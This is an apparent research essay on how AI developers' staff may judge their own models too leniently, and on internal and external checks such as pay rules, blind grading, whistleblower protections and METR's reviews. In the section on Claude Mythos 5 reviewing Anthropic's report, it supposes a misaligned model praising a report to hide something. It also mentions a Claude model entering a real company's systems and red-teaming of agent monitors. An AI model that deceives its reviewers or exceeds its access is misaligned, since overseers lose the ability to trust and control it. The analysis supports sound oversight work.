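A reviewer's job is to find faults, so an outsider might criticise a report more than its authors do for reasons unrelated to employment. Internal reviewers are a useful comparison because they do the same job but work for the developer. Anthropic published two reviews with its October 2025 report, one by two employees and one by METR. It also gave METR an internal review of the 2026 section on automated research. If internal reviewers usually find the same faults as outsiders, then the difference between authors and reviewers comes from their roles. If they repeatedly miss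 faults such as the one-sided follow-up messages, and those faults favour the company, then bias toward the employer becomes a better explanation.

The reviewers could be too lenient as well. They read Anthropic's conclusion before forming their own, which might pull their estimates towards it, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May and October 2026 reviews. They also judged models that were probably low-risk in these respects. If release pressure mainly changes verdicts on ambiguous models, reviewers and staff would agree about fairly clear ones whether or not staff lean towards their employer. The November review concerned a borderline case and was the first in which METR thought Anthropic might have been on the wrong side of a threshold, but one case can't establish a pattern.

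### How many paired judgments it would take

Suppose staff and outsiders both judge whether each model in a series has crossed a threshold. In 15% of cases only the outsiders say it has, and in the rest the two groups agree. The cases where they agree don't help to show which group is more lenient, so a standard method called a sign test uses only the disagreements.

If neither group is more lenient than the other, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. The chance that five disagreements all go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. For six, the chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. A significant result therefore requires at least six disagreements. If the groups disagree on 15% of paired determinations, that would take about 40 of them (6 / 0.15 = 40).

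Even 40 pairs might not be enough, because the number of disagreements varies by chance. With 40 pairs, the chance of getting six or more disagreements is only about 57%, and raising it to 80% takes about 52 pairs. Many more are needed if disagreements sometimes go the other way. If only the outsiders say "crossed" in 15% of cases and only the staff do in 5%, an 80% chance of detecting the lean takes around 150 pairs.

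The five reviews of Anthropic took just over a year. At that pace, 40 would take about eight years, and they would still cover only one developer and one reviewer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR assessed the risk itself rather than judging each company's own determination, so the report doesn't add four more pairs of company and outside judgments.

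For now, agreement on the overall ratings is weak evidence that staff are unbiased. Even if outsiders would reject 15% of a developer's ratings as too mild, they would have a 44% chance of accepting five in a row (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). Numerical estimates would reveal a difference sooner than ratings do, because both groups can report "not crossed" even if one thinks the danger is three times as likely as the other does.

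## Checks inside the company: reporting lines, pay, grading rules and protected dissent

It would take years to collect enough paired judgments to measure whether a developer's own experts favor its models. But the developer could change next month who receives the experts' findings, how it pays them, how they grade and what happens to anyone who disagrees. These internal checks do least about bias that comes from whom the company hired, because the experts stay the same.

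### Who receives the findings

A manager who receives an expert's finding can reject it, tone it down or hold it against the expert at the next pay review. If that manager also has to ship the model, the expert is directly exposed to the pressure to release it. A company can reduce that pressure by having experts report to someone with no launch deadline, as Boeing tried to do after the 737 MAX crashes.

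Under Anthropic's policy of July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report before informing the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the Trust must approve a report beforehand only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

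OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, refers readers to the company's Preparedness Framework for who approves a release. It also names the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the overseer for EU purposes. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives the decision to internal councils but doesn't specify which one makes the final decision.

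| Company | Who makes the final decision | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust, usually after the decision |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, which can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice | A board committee, and the Irish subsidiary's board for EU purposes |
| Google DeepMind | One or more internal councils | The company's AGI Safety Council, which periodically reviews how staff apply the framework |

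At all three companies, insiders can overrule the experts. The documents don't show who sets a staff biologist's salary or writes her performance review, which may matter more to her than who reads her report. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not name the executive above its biology and cyber leads until August 2026, when it identified her as Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) gave the testing to a single Preparedness team, which reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. Constantin worries that no single team sees the whole picture under the new arrangement. A single team could compare the standards of proof that biologists and security specialists use. But OpenAI still had the Preparedness team in February 2026, when the company applied two different standards of proof to GPT-5.3-Codex.

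Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves risk reports, interprets the policy and receives complaints that the company has broken it, and these jobs could conflict. Staff can complain to another executive instead, and a complaint about the officer must also reach a board member. Anthropic shares the full risk report with at least 200 employees, about 4% of its staff, and a lightly redacted version with most of the others. Many colleagues can therefore notice if the final report understates the evidence of risk, though they share the company's culture and own its stock.

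Since 29 April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an external review of a risk report. Zvi pointed out that it had not requested one for the August report, and thought it should at least do so for the next one. METR later reviewed two of the report's sections. The trust's power might make executives more careful even if it is never used, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it has that effect.

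### An internal auditor who reports to the board

Banks and other large companies often organise risk management into "three lines of defence". The people who run the business manage the risks they create. Risk and compliance specialists set limits and challenge those people's decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing what they claim, and report to the board so that the chief executive can't suppress their findings. At an AI developer, the rough equivalents would be the team building a model, the staff experts judging it and an auditor checking how the experts reached their judgment.

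Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that AI companies should copy this arrangement. An auditor could find risk procedures that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture than management does, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He accepts that this might not be enough, but calls it an obvious first step because other industries already know how to do it.

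The auditor could compare the grades the staff virologists originally gave with those in the final report, without being a better virologist than they are. If someone had softened 10 of 200 grades, a random sample of 40 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. She could also have noticed that Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to the five employees whose survey answers were worrying. But if all the virologists sincerely graded too leniently, the original and final grades would match and she would find nothing wrong.

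Anthropic's experience suggests that such checks find real faults. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It considered the risk of badly underestimating a model low, though this was again its own judgment. For eleven months, contractors also used Anthropic's models without biology classifiers because, according to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. A routine audit might have caught this, since an auditor who sent one forbidden test question through every platform would probably have received an answer.

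Anthropic's policy provides for regular internal reviews and a roughly annual outside check of whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. OpenAI's framework mentions legal and compliance reviews. Neither document describes an internal audit function that reports to the board. However, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for signatories to make someone, such as the head of internal audit, responsible for giving the supervisory board this kind of assurance.

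An internal auditor is still an employee, and at an AI company she may own shares in it. Many banks had all three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis and still took disastrous risks.

### Pay

A bonus for launching on time and a large shareholding both raise the cost of a false alarm in the formula for an expert's line. The staff expert in the earlier example minds a false alarm three times as much as an outsider does and a miss nine times as much. Suppose that one of his three units of false-alarm cost comes from a launch bonus and another from his shares.

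| Pay rule | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | His line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pay | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Part of his pay deferred, and lost if he misses a danger | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| No bonus tied to the release | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| No such bonus and no shares | 1 | 9 | 10% |

Deferred pay works only if somebody discovers the mistake. If an expert has $100,000 at stake but sees a 5% chance that anyone will discover a missed biological danger in time, his expected loss is $5,000. The rule would be more effective in cybersecurity, where a later tester can show that the model could already break into a target when the expert assessed it. It would also encourage experts to report "crossed" whenever they are in doubt, unless the company penalises false alarms too. Shares that vest over several years also defer pay, but they reward a high share price rather than an accurate finding.

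Removing bonuses tied to model releases is cheaper and has few drawbacks. A company could pay its biologists for careful testing and keep launch dates out of their targets, although managers might still hold a delay against them when deciding promotions.

Limits on equity would be the hardest to introduce. Anthropic's chief executive, who signs its risk reports, is a co-founder with billions of dollars in shares, so any serious limit on what signatories may own would require someone else to sign. A limit for the biologists alone would be more practical, but the company would have to pay them cash in place of shares that may be worth millions, and they would still work among colleagues who own stock.

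Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework include none of these pay rules, and Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework didn't either. Private employment contracts might include them, but outsiders can't check. Anthropic does require external reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation's reporting chain, to have no financial interest in the company, but it has no equivalent rule for the staff who write the material under review.

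Banks face stricter rules on staff pay. EU law requires them to pay risk and compliance staff independently of how the business they oversee performs. It also generally requires banks to defer at least 40% of bonuses for at least four years for staff whose decisions affect the bank's risks.

If AI staff resemble the participants in Cain's and Moore's experiments, better pay rules would make their written reports more honest but would do less to change the judgment of an expert who sincerely sees no danger.

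### Grading rules, tried on an invented panel

Suppose five staff virologists grade 40 answers in which a new model helps a novice troubleshoot harmless experiments. An answer passes if it would have solved the novice's problem. The virologists know that the model is their company's next release, and they talk to each other as they grade. They pass 18 answers, or 45%, and report that the model is "unlikely" to meet CB-1. Now suppose the company had used five additional rules.

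| Rule | Original record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the decision line before testing | No line | Apply the safeguards if at least 20 of 40 answers pass |
| Hide which model wrote each answer | 18 pass | 22 pass |
| Assign someone to argue that the model crossed | No further tests | 26 pass, after the opponent asks for a rerun with a database the model had lacked |
| Record each probability before discussion | "Unlikely" | 15%, 20%, 25%, 45% and 60%, an average of 33% that falls to 22% after discussion |
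| Publish dissent | None | The virologists at 15% and 60% each explain why they disagree with the others |

The original record would have cleared the model, and the new one would trigger the safeguards. The new record also shows that the experts were divided and that discussion made them less worried. The discussion may have corrected a mistake or pulled people towards the team's usual view, so readers would want to know which argument changed the experts' minds. The virologist at 15% might be right that good written advice rarely rescues an experiment, and the record should include her reasons too.

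A decision line set before testing mainly counters release pressure, because nobody can raise the standard after seeing an awkward score. Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) reports that 17 of 30 large heart and lung trials before 2000 found that the treatment worked. After 2000, when American researchers had to register their plans in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years, including ordinary medical care, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

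OpenAI sets its cut-offs in advance but does not treat them as binding. Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. Its original policy required the board to approve evaluations beforehand, but the company dropped this requirement in October 2024, arguing that predefined tests can miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to keep up. It now requires a positive argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. In February 2026 it conceded that showing a model had not reached its threshold for automated research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

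Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since a fixed line can be wrong. A company could still treat the line as its default and publish an explanation for each departure. Zvi expects this to fail in practice, because he thinks leading developers would change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless.

Hiding which model wrote each answer prevents graders from favouring their employer's model, but only if the set includes competitors' answers, since graders would otherwise know that every answer was their own company's. Medicine offers unusually direct evidence that hiding such information reduces bias. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 21 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment patients had received and others did not. Those who knew exaggerated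 the treatment's benefit by 36% on average, measured by odds ratios. They probably wanted the treatment to work, much as staff virologists may want their employer's model to look harmless.

Experienced staff might recognise their own model's style. The company could check by giving them 40 pairs of answers and asking which answer in each pair came from the new model. Someone guessing would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time. If staff did that well, the company should have another model rewrite all the answers in one style, or bring in graders who don't know the models.

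Recording probabilities before discussion helps protect experts from being swayed by their team's views. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues had students estimate facts such as population densities. When the students could see one another's estimates, their answers moved closer together without the group becoming more accurate. A company can also save each expert's figure and later compare it with what outsiders conclude. Experts may still guess what their manager wants before anyone has spoken, so someone outside the team should collect the numbers.

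An assigned opponent can expose weak elicitation, such as the missing database in the example. But people may discount objections from a colleague who is only playing a part. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people who played devil's advocate. The virologist who gave a probability of 60% would therefore be the best choice for the role. The company can identify her only if it has recorded everyone's estimates.

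Anthropic's closest equivalent to an assigned opponent is the internal team that criticises its assessments. Anthropic also gave an internal Stress-Testing Team the text it withheld from the public in its report on the risks of Mythos Preview, and the team was to comment on whether withholding it was appropriate. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework requires blind grading or the publication of individual probabilities.

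### Protected dissent

Experts can put their dissent on record only if it is safe for them to disagree. The law that deals most directly with staff experts is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include a biologist who judges whether a model could help someone make a weapon. It does not extend the same protection to outside contractors, such as freelance red-teamers, even if they grade the same answers.

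A protected employee can take her concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report.

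Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform officers and directors every quarter. The attorney general's first annual summary of employees' reports is due in January 2027, so there is little evidence yet of whether the law works.

The law covers concealed dangers more clearly than disputed judgments. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 40% chance that a model meets CB-1, and her colleagues say 10%. It is unclear whether a 40% chance counts as a specific and substantial danger. The company has probably not broken the act either. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and her colleagues' sincere finding would usually qualify.

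The EU's code of practice addresses biased judgment more directly. It commits signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to promoting a healthy risk culture. Its examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, surveying them anonymously about whether they feel comfortable raising concerns, and giving the people who assess risks enough independence and the right incentives to encourage an unbiased assessment. A company could follow the last example by ending release bonuses for its experts. But the examples are indicators of a healthy culture rather than duties, so a signatory could keep the bonuses and point to other measures.

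The code's example on retaliation is more specific. It covers any worker who gives the authorities information about serious risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe, and it lists dismissal, demotion, legal action, poor evaluations and a hostile workplace as forms of retaliation. Poor evaluations matter most here, because a manager can use them to punish a cautious virologist without mentioning her finding. Boeing's representatives could face similar treatment even after the company changed its reporting lines.

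Anthropic also lets staff report suspected breaches of its scaling policy anonymously, and its board receives quarterly updates. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, noted that an earlier version of the reporting rules was not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other internal policies covered violations of the law and other misconduct. The scaling policy also rules out non-disparagement agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns, a problem that OpenAI's former exit agreements had made notorious.

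These channels can't correct an expert who is sincerely too lenient, but they could help by keeping his more worried colleagues on the team.

### A model that reviewed its maker's report

Anthropic also had a copy of Claude Mythos 5, which has no shares or career at stake, review a draft of its August 2026 risk report. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosed conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models".

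The model described the text as candid and largely faithful, but wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also wrote that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, that some tests had leaked into the training data, and that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment when it could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said some of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

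The review also disclosed that the decision to raise the company's risk rating had been "genuinely contested", with senior people on both sides. Developers rarely reveal such disagreements. Anthropic could have disclosed this one itself, along with how many people took each side and why.

The model's specific criticisms of the report are more useful than its overall praise. If it points out that a filter failed, people with access to the same files can check. Relying on the praise requires trusting the model, and the praise would be least trustworthy if the model were hiding something. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model is seriously misaligned, that a misaligned model would praise the report 95% of the time and that a well-behaved one would do so 80% of the time. After a favourable review, the chance of misalignment rises to about 2.4%, so the praise is no reason for reassurance.

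In a review of a biology finding, the model's training would matter more than any motives it might have. Anthropic trained the model, chose the question it was asked and decided which files it could see. The model may also have learned how the company reasons about risk from documents like the one it was judging, and so could share the staff's blind spots.

Anthropic could test such a reviewer by removing, say, five reassuring and five alarming facts from a draft, all of them important, and asking Claude, a competitor's model and a few employees who had not worked on the report to find what was missing. If Claude noticed four of the missing reassuring facts but only one of the alarming ones, Anthropic would have evidence that its reviews favour the company. Because a review takes less than half an hour, Anthropic could repeat the test on dozens of drafts, which it could not ask its virologists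 to do.

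## External review: access, payment, the right to publish and reviewers' own ties

Every internal check relies on people who work for the developer or, in Claude's case, on a model the developer built. Outside experts can bring judgment that the company's hiring and culture have not shaped. How much that helps depends on what the company lets them see, who chooses and pays them, what they may publish, and how well they already know the people whose work they judge.

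### What outsiders get to see

Outside evaluators usually have less access to a model than staff do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they have.

An evaluator with black-box access can only prompt the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also reveals some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it.

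Suppose a virologist asks which of four changes would rescue a failed experiment, and the model picks a wrong one. With black-box access, she records a failure. With grey-box access, she might find that the model gave the wrong answer a probability of 48% and the right one 45%, so another attempt could easily succeed. With white-box access, she could train the model on similar problems and see how quickly it improves.

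The information external reviewers get can range from almost nothing to details of the training data, the safeguards and the company's own test results. The time they get can range from none before release to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which they think match three phrases in the EU's code of practice. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in practical terms.

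| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "more innovative" |

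Poor access can make outsiders miss dangers that staff would see. If the company provides only the version with safeguards, refusals may hide what the model can do. Short deadlines can also make outsiders miss dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous help in 5% of well-designed attempts, and a tester manages three attempts a day. She has a 46% chance of seeing such help at least once in four working days (1 − 0.95¹²) and a 95% chance in 20 working days (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A rushed tester can also overstate a danger, because she has no time to repeat a surprising result.

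If outside reviewers rate a model's risk lower than staff do, the reason may be that they saw less evidence. Limited access can also hide leniency among staff. Suppose that, given the same evidence, staff virologists would put the probability that a model meets CB-1 at 20% and outsiders would put it at 35%. If the outsiders tested a version that refused most of their questions, they might also say 20%, and the two groups would appear to agree.

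A review should state what access the reviewers had to the model. SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters, lists the versions it tested, and discloses any inadequate access in its public report.

Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator who works with several companies could carry trade secrets from one to another, and hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire and rooms where reviewers read documents on site.

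Preparing material for outside reviewers can also expose problems before the reviewers read it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that assembling transcripts for METR led Anthropic to find the fourth incident in which a Claude model entered a real company's systems.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A developer that chooses its own reviewer can get a lenient verdict without influencing anyone. Suppose five honest reviewers would put the probability that a model meets CB-1 at 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 45%. Choosing one at random would give 24% on average, but a developer that knew their earlier work could hire the one whose estimate would be 10%.

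| Arrangement | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer agrees to the review and pays | SecureBio, when a company covers its costs | The reviewer may want to be invited back |
| The developer agrees to the review but pays no cash | METR, which accepts free use of the models | The developer can still prefer a gentle reviewer |
| A third party assigns the reviewer at random and pays from a central pool | Pollution audits in the Gujarat experiment | It needs a large supply of qualified reviewers |
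| A government tests the model | The UK's AI Security Institute | The developer may decline |

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It says that every public report discloses which arrangement applied. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers have no organisational or financial control over its work, and SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. These rules apply and extend AEF-1, a standard SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. SecureBio also discloses conflicts of interest that don't involve funding.

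These rules remove the most obvious way to buy a favourable verdict. They may do less to reduce sincere bias, since the agents in Moore's experiments favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee. Disclosing a conflict of interest gives readers a reason to be careful, but in Cain's experiments it made advisers exaggerate more.

METR takes no cash from the companies it evaluates. For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, it accepted free tokens and used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says on its website that it uses company-provided tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are AI companies' main product and that the free ones could be worth millions of dollars. An evaluator that relies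 on free tokens for its other research risks losing them if it falls out with a developer.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose much more than disclosure in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms.

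They would also impose a cooling-off period on people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. This could matter more than the fee. The average Anthropic employee holds shares worth millions of dollars, so a reviewer on a nonprofit salary who hopes to work there next year has a strong reason not to embarrass the company. Anthropic's rule against reviewers having a financial interest in the company doesn't cover shares they might earn later.

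Three of the paper's authors work at METR, and others work for organisations that might carry out such audits. They know the practical difficulties, but they also stand to benefit if auditing grows. Still, they place the best current practice at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they define. Only at the highest level, which nobody can yet reach, could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

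Random assignment may be the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model for biological risk. A scheme could instead choose individual experts at random. If each review drew five people from a list of 60 qualified virologists, the company could not predict which five it would get. An existing evaluator could supply the equipment and security, and a central pool could pay everyone.

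Government testers don't depend on the developer for money, but they may need its consent. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. People in Britain feared that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models. The Trump administration had not published its AI security framework, and groups on both the left and the right asked it to. So even when a government is independent of the developer, the public may be unable to judge its reviews.

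### What reviewers may publish

METR's terms changed several times in 2026. For its report on four companies early in the year, METR first wrote each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic had more power over the October review of its misalignment argument, then less over the two documents METR published in November.

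| Review | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, early 2026 | Approve or withhold non-public evidence | METR reported no other important redactions beyond those it noted in the text |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Redact any part or veto the whole review | No redactions, and only minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| Acceleration of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

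A veto can distort the public record even if the developer rarely uses it. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, four of them unfavourable, and the company blocks three of those four. If the reviewers can't reveal the blocked reviews, the public sees seven, only one of which is unfavourable. Reviewers may also soften their criticism to avoid a veto. Jurkovic and colleagues don't seem to have softened their October review much, given how critical it was. They stated that Anthropic had a veto and that none of their conclusions changed while the company reviewed their draft.

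In November, METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

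Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight, but nobody cut any of its text. For the November assessment, METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They had the most access of any reviewers but could show the least of their evidence, so readers had to take much more on trust.

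That trust matters because the answer depended on how METR analysed the data. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's scores on a capability index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside scientists should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, not their judgment on hard questions. If reviewers publish their evidence and methods, others can tell which of them are competent and tough, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra was not writing on METR's behalf. METR's November assessment fell well short of her standard, though Anthropic decided on the redactions.

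Full publication is harder in biology, because a transcript showing that a model can help with a dangerous pathogen may also help someone make one. SecureBio withholds such material and consults academics, civil society groups and governments about what is too dangerous to release. Developers can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove results for being unfavourable. SecureBio also tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

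This lets someone other than the company whose model looks bad decide what is dangerous to publish, but most readers still can't see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give full reports to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A second group of outside biologists could also read the unredacted version and publish a sentence saying whether they agree.

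### Reviewers inside the building

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff, and he committed Anthropic to the idea immediately.

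The arrangement began the following month, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees equipment and a place to work, and kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six have almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that the company can't veto publication of their risk analyses.

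Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Someone inside the company can see a problem as it develops and ask the person responsible about it, whereas an outsider with a finished report sees only what its authors chose to include. For example, METR's reviewers could have compared the 16 Anthropic employees' original survey forms with the follow-up messages instead of reading summaries. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about working as an evaluator, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

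Gyges rejects the comparison with banks because a bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank can't dismiss the supervisor. METR has no such authority, and its staff know that Anthropic could end the arrangement. Gyges also thinks METR is far too small, with about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models. Six reviewers at a company of 5,300 would be about one for every 880 employees.

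Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

Gyges also traces some of METR's money to people with a stake in Anthropic. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split off from and a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges accepts that METR seems to have mostly cut the direct tie, and can't prove that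 anyone intended the RAND money to reach METR.

In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. If that sum includes the RAND grant, the grant is about 14% of it. METR also hasn't been a reliably friendly reviewer. It gave the critical verdict in October, and early in the year one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. But a reviewer can find many faults and still be more lenient than an unconnected one. To test that, Anthropic would have to give the same material to a second group with no such ties.

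Six people can't watch everything that 5,300 employees do, but a biology determination may rest on the work of a dozen specialists, and six qualified reviewers could read much of that. Anthropic's power to dismiss the reviewers is a stronger objection than their small number. The company could weaken that objection by signing a fixed-term contract that requires a public explanation if either side ends it early.

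### Could embedding recreate the bias?

An embedded reviewer avoids some of the pressures on staff. METR's employees have no launch bonus to lose at Anthropic, and Anthropic's managers don't write their performance reviews. METR's employees should also hold no shares in Anthropic.

Team culture is harder to avoid. Reviewers will eat lunch with the people they judge and get used to the same models, and they may come to see the same rivals as the main danger. Moore's agents did not become significantly more biased after a few minutes of getting to know a client, but a year of contact could have a different effect. The FAA's experience is more worrying, since its certification staff often reported outside pressure even though they worked for the government.

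Reviewers who work inside a company may judge its models more mildly after a few months because they have been won over or because they know more. An evaluator could separate these explanations by having half its team work inside the company while the other half works remotely with the same files. Suppose that after six months the embedded half put the risk at 10% and the remote half put it at 25%. The embedded reviewers would then list every fact that had reassured them and send the list to their remote colleagues. If the remote estimate fell to 12%, most of the gap came from information. If it fell only to 24%, working inside the company had probably changed how the embedded reviewers interpreted the evidence.

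Rotating embedded staff would also help. Gujarat already barred an audit firm from staying with one plant for more than three years in a row, and an organization that evaluates AI models could replace its embedded staff much sooner than that. New staff would need time to learn the company's systems, so replacing everyone at once would lose much of the benefit of embedding them.

### Biology still gets less outside review

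None of METR's five reviews of Anthropic's written arguments about risk covers chemical or biological weapons. The August 2026 risk report had a section on these weapons, but METR reviewed only the sections on misalignment and automated research.

The gap is narrower in tests before release. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for biological risks before OpenAI released them. METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release, so outsiders tested that model for both kinds of danger. The gap is clearer at Anthropic. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, but the outside examinations that Anthropic disclosed for Mythos 5.1 did not cover chemical and biological weapons.

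Testing a model is also different from reviewing the company's finding about it. SecureBio can report how many virology questions a model answers correctly without seeing how the company's biologists graded the model's research plans or why they decided that the model fell short of a threshold. METR has reviewed companies' findings about automated research, though mostly after the models were already in use. Biology has therefore had less outside review of the developers' reasoning, but whether it has also had less outside testing before release depends on the company.

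METR can't easily fill this gap, because it has said it lacks expertise in weapons. Anthropic announced in October that it was also working with the evaluator SecureBio, which is much better qualified. To check a CB-2 finding properly, SecureBio would need the access to unpublished data that it has proposed for outside assessors.
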